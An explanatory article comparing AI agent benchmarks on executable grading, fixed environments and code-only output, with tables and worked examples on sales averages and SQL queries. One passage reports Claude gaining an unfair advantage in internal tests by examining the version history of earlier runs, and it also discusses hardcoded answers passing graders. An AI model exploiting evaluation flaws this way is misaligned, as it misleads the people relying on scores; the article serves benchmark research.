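# How AI agent benchmarks differ in running the agent's output, fixing the environment and accepting only code

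## What are executable evaluation, fixed environments and code-only output?

An AI agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a grading procedure that researchers use to measure how well AI agents do some kind of work. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by acting on an environment over several steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Agent benchmarks cover work such as repairing software, completing tasks on websites, operating a desktop computer and analysing data. Most earlier tests of language models consisted of questions, and researchers compared the replies with an answer key. An agent's work is harder to grade because it may be a repaired program, an edited spreadsheet or a cancelled order, and there is usually more than one good way to produce it.

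Three design choices largely determine what an agent benchmark's score can mean. In executable evaluation, the grader runs what the agent produced, or inspects the effects of its actions, instead of comparing text. A fixed environment returns to the same starting state before every run. Code-only output means the agent may submit, or act through, only program code. Many benchmarks combine all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but they are separate decisions and each leaves something different untested.

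### The parts of a benchmark

A task begins with an instruction, usually a sentence or a paragraph of ordinary language. It also needs an environment, meaning the files, programs, websites or whole computer that the agent acts on, in a definite starting condition. The agent acts through an action interface, such as a mouse and keyboard, a terminal for typed commands, or a cell for running code. It eventually leaves an output, which may be a typed answer, a program or a changed environment. A grader then decides whether the agent did the task. The grader may be a script, a set of tests, a person, or another language model (an "LLM judge").

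An agent's report of what it has done can be wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

The model works on the task only through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop of action and observation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as the model and its scaffold together, and counts the action interface as one of the scaffold's six components. A benchmark score therefore measures the combination of model and scaffold.

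A grader gives a false pass when it accepts work that does not meet the task, and a false fail when it rejects work that does. False fails can lower a score substantially. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher at the company then found several faults, including a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The two scores do not show how much of the gain came from fixing the grader and how much from changing the scaffold.

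### The three choices

When the output is a program, executable evaluation usually means running unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) grades repairs to real Python projects by running the projects' tests. When the output is a changed environment, the grader can use a state check, a script that reads files, records or settings after the agent stops and compares them with the goal. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades desktop tasks this way, for instance by opening the finished spreadsheet or checking the browser's cookies.

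The alternative to executable evaluation is reference matching, which compares the agent's output or sequence of actions with a stored answer without running anything. Xie and colleagues object that this method allows only one solution to each task and penalises other correct ones. The objection is serious when the output is a program or a series of clicks, but much weaker when a question has one short answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. Anthropic's guide accepts exact matching for questions of that kind.

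Designers usually fix an environment by putting it in a container or a virtual machine. A container packages programs and files so that they run apart from the rest of a computer while sharing the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, including the operating system. Its operator can save the machine's complete state as a snapshot and return to it at any time. Designers can also fix a website by hosting a private copy. For research questions, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live web search with a fixed collection of documents, so that agents tested months apart search the same material.

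A live environment is a real website or service that changes outside the benchmark's control. Isolating the agent and fixing its environment are separate matters, and a benchmark can do either without the other. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats isolation mainly as a safety measure, and distinguishes limits on the agent's tools, on its access to the host machine and on its access to the network. A container with an open internet connection may start every run with identical files, yet the websites the agent sees may change from day to day. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) combines live and fixed elements. It draws its tasks from real sessions on live servers, then grades the agent's effects under deterministic replay to keep changes in those servers from affecting the results.

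A code-only requirement may apply to what the agent submits, what it does along the way, or both. SWE-bench restricts the submission, which must be a patch (a file listing the lines of code to change). In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), the agent also acts through code. It writes some, a separate program executes it inside a container, and the agent reads the response and writes more. OSWorld is a borderline case. Its agents send their actions as lines of Python, but those lines stand for mouse movements and keystrokes that can operate any application on the desktop, so OSWorld is not code-only if the label is meant to describe what an agent can and cannot do.

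Existing benchmarks show that each property can occur without another:

- **Code-only output without executable evaluation.** Spider is a collection of questions for a model to translate into database queries. Its official metric, as Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, describe it, splits each query into clauses and compares them with the reference clauses, running neither query.
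- **A fixed environment without executable evaluation.** An example in UK AISI's documentation sets the agent to find a secret string inside a container. The grader only looks for that string in the agent's answer.
- **Executable evaluation and a fixed environment without code-only output.** In *MCPMark* (2025) the agent starts from a defined state and calls tools that software services make available to models. A script then checks the final state.
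- **Executable evaluation without a fixed environment.** Some OSWorld tasks concern values that change, such as a researcher's citation count. The grading script fetches the current figure when it runs.

### One task under every design

For example, an agent might be given a file that lists sales by region, with one blank entry, and told to ignore blanks and save the name of the region with the highest mean sales.

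| Region | Sales | Mean, ignoring blanks | Mean, counting the blank as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10, 20 | 15 | 15 |
| South | 18, blank | 18 | 9 |
| East | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The answer is south. A program that counts the blank as zero halves south's mean and wrongly picks east.

Suppose four agents attempt this. The first writes a correct program that looks nothing like the designer's reference program. The second writes the program that counts the blank as zero. The third writes a program that only writes "south", whatever the file contains. The fourth opens the file in a spreadsheet, works out the means there and saves the right name, so it has no code to submit. The first three also run their programs, so all four agents save a name and report it.

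| Grader | Correct program, written differently | Blank counted as zero | Always writes "south" | Spreadsheet, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the program's text with the reference | Rejects (false fail) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects (false fail) |
| Compares the reported answer with "south" | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Runs the program on the supplied file | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects (false fail) |
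| Runs the program on the supplied file and on fresh files | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects (false fail) |
| Checks the saved file | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Comparing program text correctly rejects the faulty program, but only because it rejects nearly every program. Scoring programs by their similarity to the reference could do worse, by ranking the faulty program above a correct one. In pandas, a widely used Python library for data tables, the averaging function skips blanks by default, so the faulty program might differ from the reference only by a short command that fills blanks with zeros. A correct program written as a loop might share almost no lines with the reference.

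Running the program is better, but it catches the error only because of these particular numbers. If south's one figure had been 40, counting the blank as zero would have given south a mean of 20, so south would still have led and the faulty program would have passed.

Catching the program that always writes "south" takes a second data file. If south's 18 becomes 12 and nothing else changes, east leads with 16 and the program is wrong. The program that counts blanks as zero gets this new file right, however, because south comes last whether its mean is 12 or 6. Neither file catches both programs, so a grader needs to run each program on both files. Zhong and colleagues used the same idea to grade database queries. They made small alterations to each reference query, generated random databases, and kept the databases on which an altered query and the original gave different results. A single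 database failed to expose 5% of the altered queries, while 1,000 random ones exposed more than 99%.

Accepting the program that always writes "south" would be a false pass if the task were to write a program for any file of this kind. But the task here is to save a name, and the saved name is correct. An agent could have worked out the means from four numbers without any program and written down the result, which is a good way to do the job. It could also have guessed, with a one-in-three chance of being right, and a correct guess would have produced an identical file.

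For each of the four agents, checking the reported answer gives the same result as checking the saved file. The results would differ for an agent that reported "south" but saved nothing, as in the flight-booking example.

The code-only rule matters when an agent answers with a spreadsheet. A grader that runs programs has nothing to run, so it rejects the answer even if it is correct. This case doesn't arise if the agent can act only through code, because it has no spreadsheet application to open. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) instead sets data-science tasks on a full desktop and lets the agent use any available application, provided that the final outputs satisfy the evaluator.

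A live environment could change the result in every row of the table. Suppose the file sits on a company's server, and somebody fills in the blank with a 2 after the designer has stored the answer. South's mean falls to 10 and the right answer becomes east, so a grader that still has "south" as the answer fails every agent that does the work properly. A container holding the original file prevents this, as long as somebody resets it between runs. If the previous run's saved answer is still there, an agent that does nothing passes the state check. Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem in some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history of earlier runs.

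In every version of the task, the agent is also given the right file. In an office, someone would first have to find it, perhaps among several with similar names, and check that it was current. A benchmark that supplies the file removes that part of the work, however good its grader. AgenticDataBench loads the dataset into the container in advance, whereas DSAgentBench makes locating, retrieving and loading data a separate category of task. Old results from SWE-bench suggest how much finding the right files can matter. Claude 2, a model from 2023, resolved 4.8% of the software issues when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the real repair had changed, and 1.96% when a keyword search chose the files.

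*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that help sort these problems. Task validity holds when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. A lucky guess of "south" violates task validity because the agent may be unable to average a column of figures, even though the grader is right to accept the saved name. Rejecting the spreadsheet answer violates outcome validity because the agent did what the instruction required. Both conditions are "if and only if", so a fail needs as much interpretation as a pass.

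## How do the main benchmarks differ on the three choices?

Papers that introduce a new agent benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones. Three of these tables, published between 2024 and 2026, cover many of the best-known benchmarks for web, software, desktop and data-science agents. All three have a column for whether a benchmark has an "executable" environment, but the word does not always mean the same thing, and some entries conflict with the benchmarks' own papers. For example, one table records no execution-based grading for DS-1000, a set of a thousand data-science programming problems, but *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a grader that runs the submitted programs.

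### Three published tables

In 2024, Xie and colleagues published a table comparing OSWorld with 16 other benchmarks. One column lists the type of "controllable executable environment" each benchmark has, mainly code, web, mobile or computer, with a cross for none. They call an environment executable if the agent can explore it freely, rather than only predict the next step in recorded demonstrations. Another column counts "execution-based evaluation functions", the distinct pieces of grading code that decide whether an agent succeeded.

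The two columns nearly match. Seven benchmarks have neither an environment nor any such functions, nine have both, and AssistGUI has two functions but no environment. For agents that click through websites and applications, having an executable environment and grading by execution are nearly the same thing, because a script can inspect the final state of a website only if there is a working website. The two are distinct for agents that write programs, because a grader can run a program that the agent never had a chance to run.

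*Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of data work in professional software and compares it with 11 others. The environment column in its comparison table has only ticks and crosses. The table also lists the number of execution-based functions, and these figures match those of Xie and colleagues for all five benchmarks in both tables. This is weak confirmation, since Xie and Cao are authors of both papers.

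In 2026, Rahman and colleagues compared DSAgentBench with ten other benchmarks in a ten-column table. One column covers "controlled" executable environments, and each entry is a tick, a cross or the word "code". The only column about how the grader works covers whether the benchmark evaluates charts.

DSAgentBench is the only benchmark in that table with a full tick in every column. Likewise, Xie and colleagues credit only OSWorld with tasks that span several applications. Researchers who introduce a benchmark have good reason to choose columns that show what is new about it, so this need not be unfair. But those columns may leave out what a reader needs to interpret a score.

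Papers also differ on whether having many grading functions counts for or against a benchmark. Xie and colleagues treat their 134 grading functions as evidence of varied and demanding tasks. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a competitor to the machine-learning task suite MLAgentBench, lists that suite's need for a separate evaluator for each task as a limitation, because it makes the suite harder to extend. The number of functions also does not show how thorough the grading is. SWE-bench has only one function in the table by Cao and colleagues, but that function runs different tests for each task, about 121 on average.

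### Where the entries conflict

A fourth table, from *DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), helps to check the others. *DA-Code* introduces a benchmark of data-analysis projects and compares it with four earlier data-science benchmarks. Like the other tables, this one records which benchmarks have a controllable executable environment. The entries for five benchmarks show where the problem is. A dash means that the benchmark is not in that table.

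| Benchmark | Environment, in the Spider2-V paper | Grading functions, in the Spider2-V paper | Environment, in the DA-Code paper | Environment, in the DSAgentBench paper | Design in the benchmark's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | No | 1 | – | – | The model writes a patch, and the grader runs tests |
| DS-1000 | No | 0 | No | No | The model completes a program, and the grader runs it |
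| MLAgentBench | Yes | 13 | Yes | No | The agent edits and runs files, and a script scores the result |
| DA-Code | – | – | Yes | "Code" | The agent runs commands in a container, and scripts check its output |
| DSEval | – | – | – | Yes | Code runs in a Python session, and scripts check the result and the session |

Both SWE-bench entries are defensible, though they look contradictory, because only the grader had an environment for running code. In the original experiments, Jimenez and colleagues gave a model the description of a software fault and some of the project's files, and the model wrote a patch without running anything. The grader then ran the project's tests in an environment the researchers had prepared for that version of the software.

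Even so, the cross describes the experiments of 2023 better than it describes the benchmark. SWE-bench requires only a patch, so the scaffold determines whether an agent can run the code and test its repair before submitting. A patch that passes after ten rounds of trial and error gets the same score as one the model wrote without running the code, although the two are evidence of different abilities.

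The zero for DS-1000 is harder to defend and looks like a simple mistake. Lai and colleagues run each program on test inputs and compare its outputs with correct ones. For about a fifth of the problems, they also check that the program uses or avoids particular commands. Cao and colleagues may have meant to count only functions that examine an environment in which the agent has acted, but then SWE-bench should also have zero. They can't have excluded DS-1000 for comparing outputs with stored results either, because some of Spider2-V's own functions copy a finished file out of the virtual machine and compare it with a correct version. Tao Yu is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with DS-1000 is an unlikely explanation.

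Huang, Luo and colleagues describe DS-1000's evaluation method as "Pass@K", which is also unhelpful because it doesn't specify what the grader counts as a pass. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

Two tables list MLAgentBench as having an environment, and one lists it as lacking one. On any ordinary reading, it has an executable environment. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 tasks in which an agent reads and writes files, executes code and inspects the outputs. The benchmark's documentation describes each task as an interactive environment. An agent can run many experiments before its final submission, while the evaluation script stays in a folder of hidden files.

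Rahman and colleagues may have given MLAgentBench a cross because of the word "controlled". Its documentation recommends running it in a container but does not require this, so two laboratories could run it under different conditions. DSEval, which has a tick, restores its Python session to a known state before each problem by default. But Rahman and colleagues do not draw this distinction in their text, where they list both benchmarks among those that test code through "static execution". That description fits DS-1000, where the model writes an answer and stops, but not an agent that runs an experiment, reads the result and tries something else.

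Their text also wrongly describes DA-Code as confined to a notebook, a document in which people write and run short pieces of code, with no access to the operating system. Huang, Luo and colleagues give the agent a Linux container and let it issue Bash commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The entry "code" is fair if it means that the agent has no graphical applications to click on.

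Some labels mislead because a benchmark contains more than one design. Xie and colleagues' label for AgentBench, "multi-isolated", suggests several separate environments, but nothing runs in its web-browsing tasks. *AgentBench* (2023) takes these from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded website tasks, and scores each predicted step against the recorded one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly lists Mind2Web among environments that give the agent a browser. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has no browser and instead shows the model pages saved while people carried out tasks on 137 real websites.

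Correct entries can also go out of date. *WorkArena* (2024) tests agents on office tasks in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage requests, equipment and records. Xie and colleagues list it with 29 task templates and about 23,000 tasks. A year later, *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) listed 33 templates and 19,912 tasks. Two papers that report a WorkArena score may therefore have used different tasks.

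### Three meanings of "executable"

Most of these conflicts arise because authors use "executable" in three senses. They may mean that the agent acts in a running environment, where it can observe the effects of its clicks and commands. They may mean that the grader runs the program the agent submitted. Or they may mean that a script inspects the files, records or settings the agent left behind. The last two senses describe forms of executable evaluation. The first describes the agent's working conditions, and a benchmark can offer such an environment however it grades the result.

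The difference affects how to interpret a pass. If the agent acted in a running environment, its score partly reflects whether it noticed and corrected its own mistakes. If the grader ran the submission, a pass is evidence that the program works on the tested inputs. If a script inspected the final state, a pass is evidence that the right result exists, regardless of how the agent reached it.

In the original SWE-bench experiments, the grader ran the submission but the model had no running environment. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the agent acts on working websites and scripts inspect the results of many tasks, but the agent submits no program to run. DSEval runs the agent's output, fixes the environment and accepts only code. Its agents write code for a live Python session, and the grader checks what the code returned and what happened to the data in the session.

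Spider2-V has all three as well, though not in every task. Its agents work on a running desktop. For some tasks, a script compares a finished file with a correct one. For others, it looks up a setting, such as a program's schedule for transferring data. For a third group, the grader starts the data-processing job the agent set up and checks the logs to see whether the job finished successfully. Cao and colleagues count all of these as execution-based functions, although only the last involves running what the agent built.

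None of the three meanings implies a fixed environment. Spider2-V has a tick for its executable environment, but its virtual machine is connected to the real internet. Xie and colleagues use the word "controllable", which comes closer, but their column still combines whether the agent can act with whether researchers can restore the starting conditions.

### Fifteen benchmarks compared

A more informative comparison covers what the grader examines, what environment the agent has, how the agent acts and what it submits. The table below makes this comparison for 15 benchmarks, four of which need introducing. GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. HumanEval has 164 short, handwritten programming problems. AndroidWorld sets 116 tasks in Android phone apps. MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate machine-learning models.

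An asterisk marks a row based on other researchers' descriptions. Xie and colleagues describe GAIA, Lai and colleagues describe HumanEval, and AndroidWorld is described both by Cao and colleagues and in *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). The other rows follow the benchmarks' own papers and documentation, or later papers that build on them.

| Benchmark | What the grader runs or inspects | Agent's environment | How the agent acts | What the agent submits |
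|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Runs nothing; compares each predicted action with a recorded one | None; saved web pages | Names a page element and an operation | A predicted action at each step |
| WebArena | Inspects site data and pages for some tasks; compares typed answers for others | Fixed; self-hosted websites | Browser actions | A changed site, a page reached or an answer |
| WorkArena | Inspects database records and open pages | Remotely hosted ServiceNow software | Browser actions | Changed records, a page reached or an answer |
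| GAIA* | Runs nothing; compares answers | None supplied | Depends on the scaffold | A short answer |
| OSWorld | Inspects files, settings and other final state | Fixed virtual machine; live data in some tasks | Mouse and keyboard, sent as Python | The computer's final state |
| AndroidWorld* | Inspects the phone's final state, such as its message database | Running Android apps | Graphical interface | The phone's final state |
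| HumanEval* | Runs the code on test cases | None | Writes one answer | Code |
| SWE-bench | Runs the project's tests on the patched code | None in the original experiments; a scaffold can add one | Depends on the scaffold | A patch |
| DS-1000 | Runs the code on test inputs; also checks some programs for required or forbidden commands | None; the grader uses fixed software versions | Writes one answer | Code that fills a gap in a program |
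| DSEval | Runs the code; inspects its result and the session's data | Python session, restored before each problem | Code | Code |
| DA-Code | Inspects tables, charts, predictions and text | Fixed container | Bash, Python and SQL | Output files or text |
| MLAgentBench | Scores the final submission with a hidden script | Folder of starting files; container recommended | Reads, edits and runs files | The result of its experiments |
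| MLE-bench | Scores predictions | Container image supplied | Depends on the scaffold | A file of predictions |
| Spider2-V | Inspects files and settings; runs some finished data jobs | Virtual machine with internet access; real online accounts in about a third of tasks | Mouse and keyboard, including typed code | The final state of the computer and accounts |
| DSAgentBench | Inspects files, charts and trained models; also uses an LLM judge in about 10% of tasks | Virtual machine restored from a snapshot, with web access | Mouse and keyboard, including typed code | Final outputs |

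### Patterns by field

The web benchmarks use similar actions, mainly clicking, typing and choosing options, and none requires code. They differ most in what happens after an action. Mind2Web doesn't carry out the action. It compares the element the model chose to click with the recorded one, then shows the next recorded page whether or not the choice was right. The model never has to recover from a mistake, but it also gets no credit for a different route that would have worked.

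This is one reason Mind2Web's two main scores can be far apart. The system that Deng and colleagues built in 2023, using its largest specially trained model, chose the right action in 52.0% of steps on the test tasks most similar to its training data. These tasks take about seven actions on average, and the system got every step right in only 5.2% of them. The score for whole tasks is closer to a measure of finished work.

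Researchers still use Mind2Web's recordings. *Why Generate a Click?* (October 2026) gives a model up to 64 page elements to choose from at each step, always including the recorded one. The paper also runs WebArena tasks on freshly reset websites, but that result measures completed tasks rather than single choices from a list.

The same tasks can also be used in more than one design. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) uses Mind2Web's step-by-step scores and adds an evaluation on live websites, because results on the recordings poorly predict success on whole tasks. A reader therefore has to check whether a "Mind2Web result" comes from saved pages or the live web.

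WebArena, often the standard example of grading by results, grades only some of its tasks that way. Scripts inspect the website after tasks that change something, such as a page or an order. If the task is to find information, such as the date of the user's last shampoo purchase, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one, using a language model when people could phrase the answer in several ways. The overall success rate combines these methods. According to *WorkArena++* (2024), WorkArena's agents use a remotely hosted copy of ServiceNow, whereas researchers can run WebArena's websites on their own machines.

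Benchmarks for desktops and phones are the most alike. The agent uses a graphical interface, the software responds, and a script checks what has changed. Xu and colleagues explain that an agent succeeds at an AndroidWorld messaging task, for example, only if the intended message appears in the phone's database. Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are exceptions because they are impossible, for instance because the software no longer has the feature the user wants. The agent passes these tasks by declaring that they cannot be done, so the grader relies on what the agent reports.

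HumanEval and SWE-bench both accept only code and grade it by running tests. Their rows in the table are nearly the same, but their tasks are very different. A HumanEval solution averages about six lines. Jimenez and colleagues report that a SWE-bench project averages 438,000 lines, and the agent must find the few that need to change. Readers can use the three design choices to help work out what a score is evidence of, but not how hard the tasks are.

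The data-science benchmarks vary most. DS-1000 is close to HumanEval, since a model fills a gap in a program and the grader runs the program. DSEval adds a session that already contains data and checks that the agent has not altered anything it should have left alone. In *Benchmarking Data Science Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave four agents the same question about a table of populations, and one changed the original figures while working out its answer. A grader that checked only the answer could have missed this change, which might spoil the user's later work.

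DA-Code limits what an agent can do rather than what it submits. The agent works through typed commands and programs, but the grader mostly examines the resulting tables, charts and predictions. Huang, Luo and colleagues call this execution-based evaluation, while they describe the method of two other benchmarks as "output match". But for tables, the agent runs the code that produces them, and the grader only checks whether the required columns exactly match a reference.

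MLE-bench tests programming without a code-only rule. The agent has to build a machine-learning model, but OpenAI's instructions ask for a file of predictions, which the grader scores. According to the MLE-bench documentation, the designers deliberately made no assumptions about the agent that produces the file. A pass is evidence that the predictions are accurate, but the score doesn't show whether the code is readable or would work on next year's data.

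Machine-learning tasks often have no single correct result, so designers must decide how good a result has to be, and their standards differ. According to its documentation, *MLAgentBench* counts a run as successful if it improves on the starting program's performance by more than 10%. Rahman and colleagues set minimum levels, such as 0.7 on a measure of accuracy. DA-Code gives partial credit on a scale between a baseline and a best score, and MLE-bench compares agents with the people who entered the original contests. Success rates from these benchmarks therefore cannot sensibly be compared with one another, even if the benchmarks have the same tick for executable grading.

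Spider2-V, like DSAgentBench, places data work on a full desktop, and both start each task from a snapshot. In Spider2-V, the snapshot fixes the virtual machine but not the whole environment, because 170 of the 494 tasks need real user accounts, often with online services that the researchers do not control. Cao and colleagues reset those accounts by sending commands to the services, and for some tasks they fetch the current correct answer from the internet when grading.

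## What does running an answer show that matching it to a reference does not?

Running an answer can show that it works even if it looks nothing like the reference, which matching cannot do. The amount of correct work that matching rejects varies. Zhong and colleagues found that a careful form of matching wrongly rejected about 2.6% of database queries, while *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) found that matching against one recorded route halved a phone agent's measured success rate. However, a wrong answer may still pass when it is run, if it behaves correctly on the few inputs the grader tries.

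### How matching works

For a program or database query, the strictest grader compares the text with the reference character by character, so an extra space can make an answer fail. Looser graders first remove differences that can't matter, such as the order of some clauses in a query. Others give partial credit for similarity. For example, BLEU, a measure devised for machine translation, scores a text by how many short runs of words it shares with the reference.

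In Mind2Web's recorded web sessions, the model sees the actions that a person had taken so far as well as the saved page, and names a page element and an operation. Deng and colleagues accept any element on a list of equivalents, so a model doesn't fail for choosing the second of two identical links. They score the operation by the words it shares with the recorded one, using a measure called F1:

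F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. If the person typed "New York City" and the model types "New York", P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are correct.

Partial scores of this kind can mislead. Most actions in Mind2Web are clicks, so a program that always answers "click" earns an operation score above 80%, according to *Ponder & Press* (2024). That program still fails every step that requires typing or choosing from a menu.

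Some models see only a screenshot and answer with a point on it. *SeeClick* (2024) counts the answer as correct if the point falls inside the target element's box. *AnchorGUI* (2026) still uses similar rules for phone screens. A tap must hit the recorded target, a scroll must go in the recorded direction, and typed text must be the same as the recorded text or similar enough.

Short final answers are the simplest to match to a reference. The grader usually standardises details such as capital letters and commas in numbers, then compares the result with the stored answer. The main difficulty is deciding how much variation to allow, as when the CORE-Bench grader rejected "96.12".

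### A wrong query that returns the right rows

Suppose a user asks for everyone aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice", an example adapted from Zhong and colleagues. One database holds Alice Moss, aged 34; Alice Reed, aged 51; and Tom Hale, aged 20. A larger database holds the same three people and Alice Wood, aged 19.

| Condition in the query | Correct? | Same text as the reference? | Result on the small database | Result on the larger database |
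|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'` | Yes (the reference) | Yes | Moss, Reed | Moss, Reed |
| `age > 33 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'` | Yes, for ages in whole years | No | Moss, Reed | Moss, Reed |
| `name LIKE '%Alice%'` | No | No | Moss, Reed | Moss, Reed, Wood |
| `age > 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'` | No | No | Reed | Reed |

Text matching wrongly rejects the query with `age > 33`. Running the queries on the small database avoids that error but wrongly accepts the query that ignores age, because every Alice in that database happens to be old enough. A database that included Alice Wood, who is too young, would expose the mistake.

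If the reference is right, strict text matching never accepts a wrong query, and running never rejects a query that is equivalent to the reference. The true success rate therefore lies between the two scores:

text-match rate ≤ true success rate ≤ pass rate on many databases ≤ pass rate on one of them

Zhong and colleagues measured these gaps on 21 submissions to Spider, each answering the same 1,034 questions. They treated the result on many databases as the truth. The table gives errors as a percentage of all queries, with the figure for the worst submission in brackets. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

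| Method | False passes | False fails | Kendall's tau with the many-database ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching clauses, after repairs to the metric | 0.5% (2.0%) | 2.6% (8.1%) | 0.91 |
| Running on one database | 6.5% (9.0%) | None | 0.98 |

Running answers on a single database produced about twice as many errors as the repaired matching metric, but it ranked the submissions better because its errors raised every score by a similar amount. The matching metric's errors affected submissions less evenly, and it scored one of the better ones about eight percentage points too low. Running on a single database might therefore be the better choice for finding the best system, but not for measuring how often a system is right.

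The repairs mattered more than the choice between matching and running. Spider's official script accidentally ignored the conditions that link one table to another, and its tau was only 0.40. False passes on one database became more common as queries got more complex, reaching 11.0% in the hardest category.

Zhong and colleagues checked their standard by examining 100 queries that clause matching had rejected but that had passed on every database. All 100 were correct. This is good evidence that clause matching rejects correct queries, but weaker evidence about whether wrong queries can pass on every database.

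A query can also satisfy the user even though its result doesn't match the reference result. If someone asks for the oldest person, a query that returns the name and the age is useful, but it fails if the reference returns only the name. A query can also return the right rows but run slowly because it does needless work.

### Judging a program without running it

Similarity scores are less reliable than clause matching. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, which has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. They ran programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and calculated each program's BLEU score, which measures its similarity to the reference. On four randomly chosen problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher.

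A program that fails a test the reference passes must behave differently from the reference, so a high similarity score for that program is misleading. But a program can pass seven or eight tests and still be wrong. The four plots are enough to show that no BLEU threshold would reliably separate correct programs from incorrect ones on these problems, but they don't show how often BLEU would rank two models in the wrong order.

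Mathematical proof is another alternative to running code. Some tools can prove that two database queries always return the same result, but Zhong and colleagues note that these tools do not cover sorting or comparisons between decimal numbers. No general method can determine whether the results always match for every pair of queries.

A language model can also read a program and judge whether it is correct. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues mention "execution-free evaluation" among the variations on SWE-bench in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025). A model that judges patches this way could accept one that looks nothing like the reference, and nobody would have to install the project. But its verdict is a prediction about how the code will behave, and someone would have to run or review some of the patches to find out how accurate those predictions are.

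Im and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a related task, reviewing an agent's proposed phone actions before the agent took them. Only 53% of the actions it flagged as errors were wrong. Its reviews led the agent to correct 80 mistakes but also to spoil 127 correct actions. These figures are weak evidence of how well current models judge patches, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and choosing a button is different from repairing software. But they illustrate why a judge needs to be tested on correct work as well as on mistakes.

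### Does matching reject good routes?

Xie and colleagues object that matching allows only one solution per task. This objection is plausible for websites and apps, where a user can often reach the same page through a menu, a search box or a shortcut. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem in Mind2Web, where the whole task fails if the agent takes a valid action that is missing from the recording.

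The argument applies to the way most designers have built recorded benchmarks, but designers can also store several acceptable actions to match against. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a benchmark loses by storing only one.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* introduced the web agent SeeAct and provides an early comparison. The researchers tested four systems on 90 Mind2Web tasks, using both the recordings and the live websites. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller language model, had been trained on the recordings. In the last row, a person located the page element that SeeAct had described.

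| System | Recording, every step correct | Recording, one wrong step allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct with a person locating elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

FLAN-T5-XL narrowly beat SeeAct on the recordings, but SeeAct completed about four times as many tasks on live websites. Under strict scoring, FLAN-T5-XL completed only four recorded tasks and SeeAct three, so that reversal alone could be chance. With one error allowed, FLAN-T5-XL's score on the recordings was twice SeeAct's, which is firmer evidence. Training on the recordings may have helped FLAN-T5-XL by teaching it the habits of the people who made them.

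The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the variety of workable plans. But in the live test, a person judged success, the researchers replaced tasks that no longer worked, and the agents could recover from mistakes. The SeeAct comparison can't separate these possible causes. *UItron* (2025) attributes differences between recorded and live results to recovery from mistakes, since one failed step in a recording fails the task, while a live agent can go back and try again.

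MobiBench comes closer because it includes valid actions other than the recorded one at each step of a phone task. Im and colleagues had 27 people mark these alternatives in recordings of the tasks. Two language models suggested candidates, and three people checked each step. The collection has 508 tasks and an average of 2.95 valid actions per step.

They then graded one agent, powered by GPT-4.1, in four ways on tasks from AndroidWorld.

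| Grading method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Matching one recorded action per step | 16.18% |
| Matching any valid action per step | 33.97% |
| AndroidWorld's checks on the running phone | 30.63% |
| People judging the live runs | 32.27% |

The first two rows differ only in how many actions the grader accepts, so other valid actions account for the whole gap between them. This strongly supports Xie and colleagues' objection to storing one route. Storing more actions also brought the overall score close to the human one, which is evidence that matching can be accurate.

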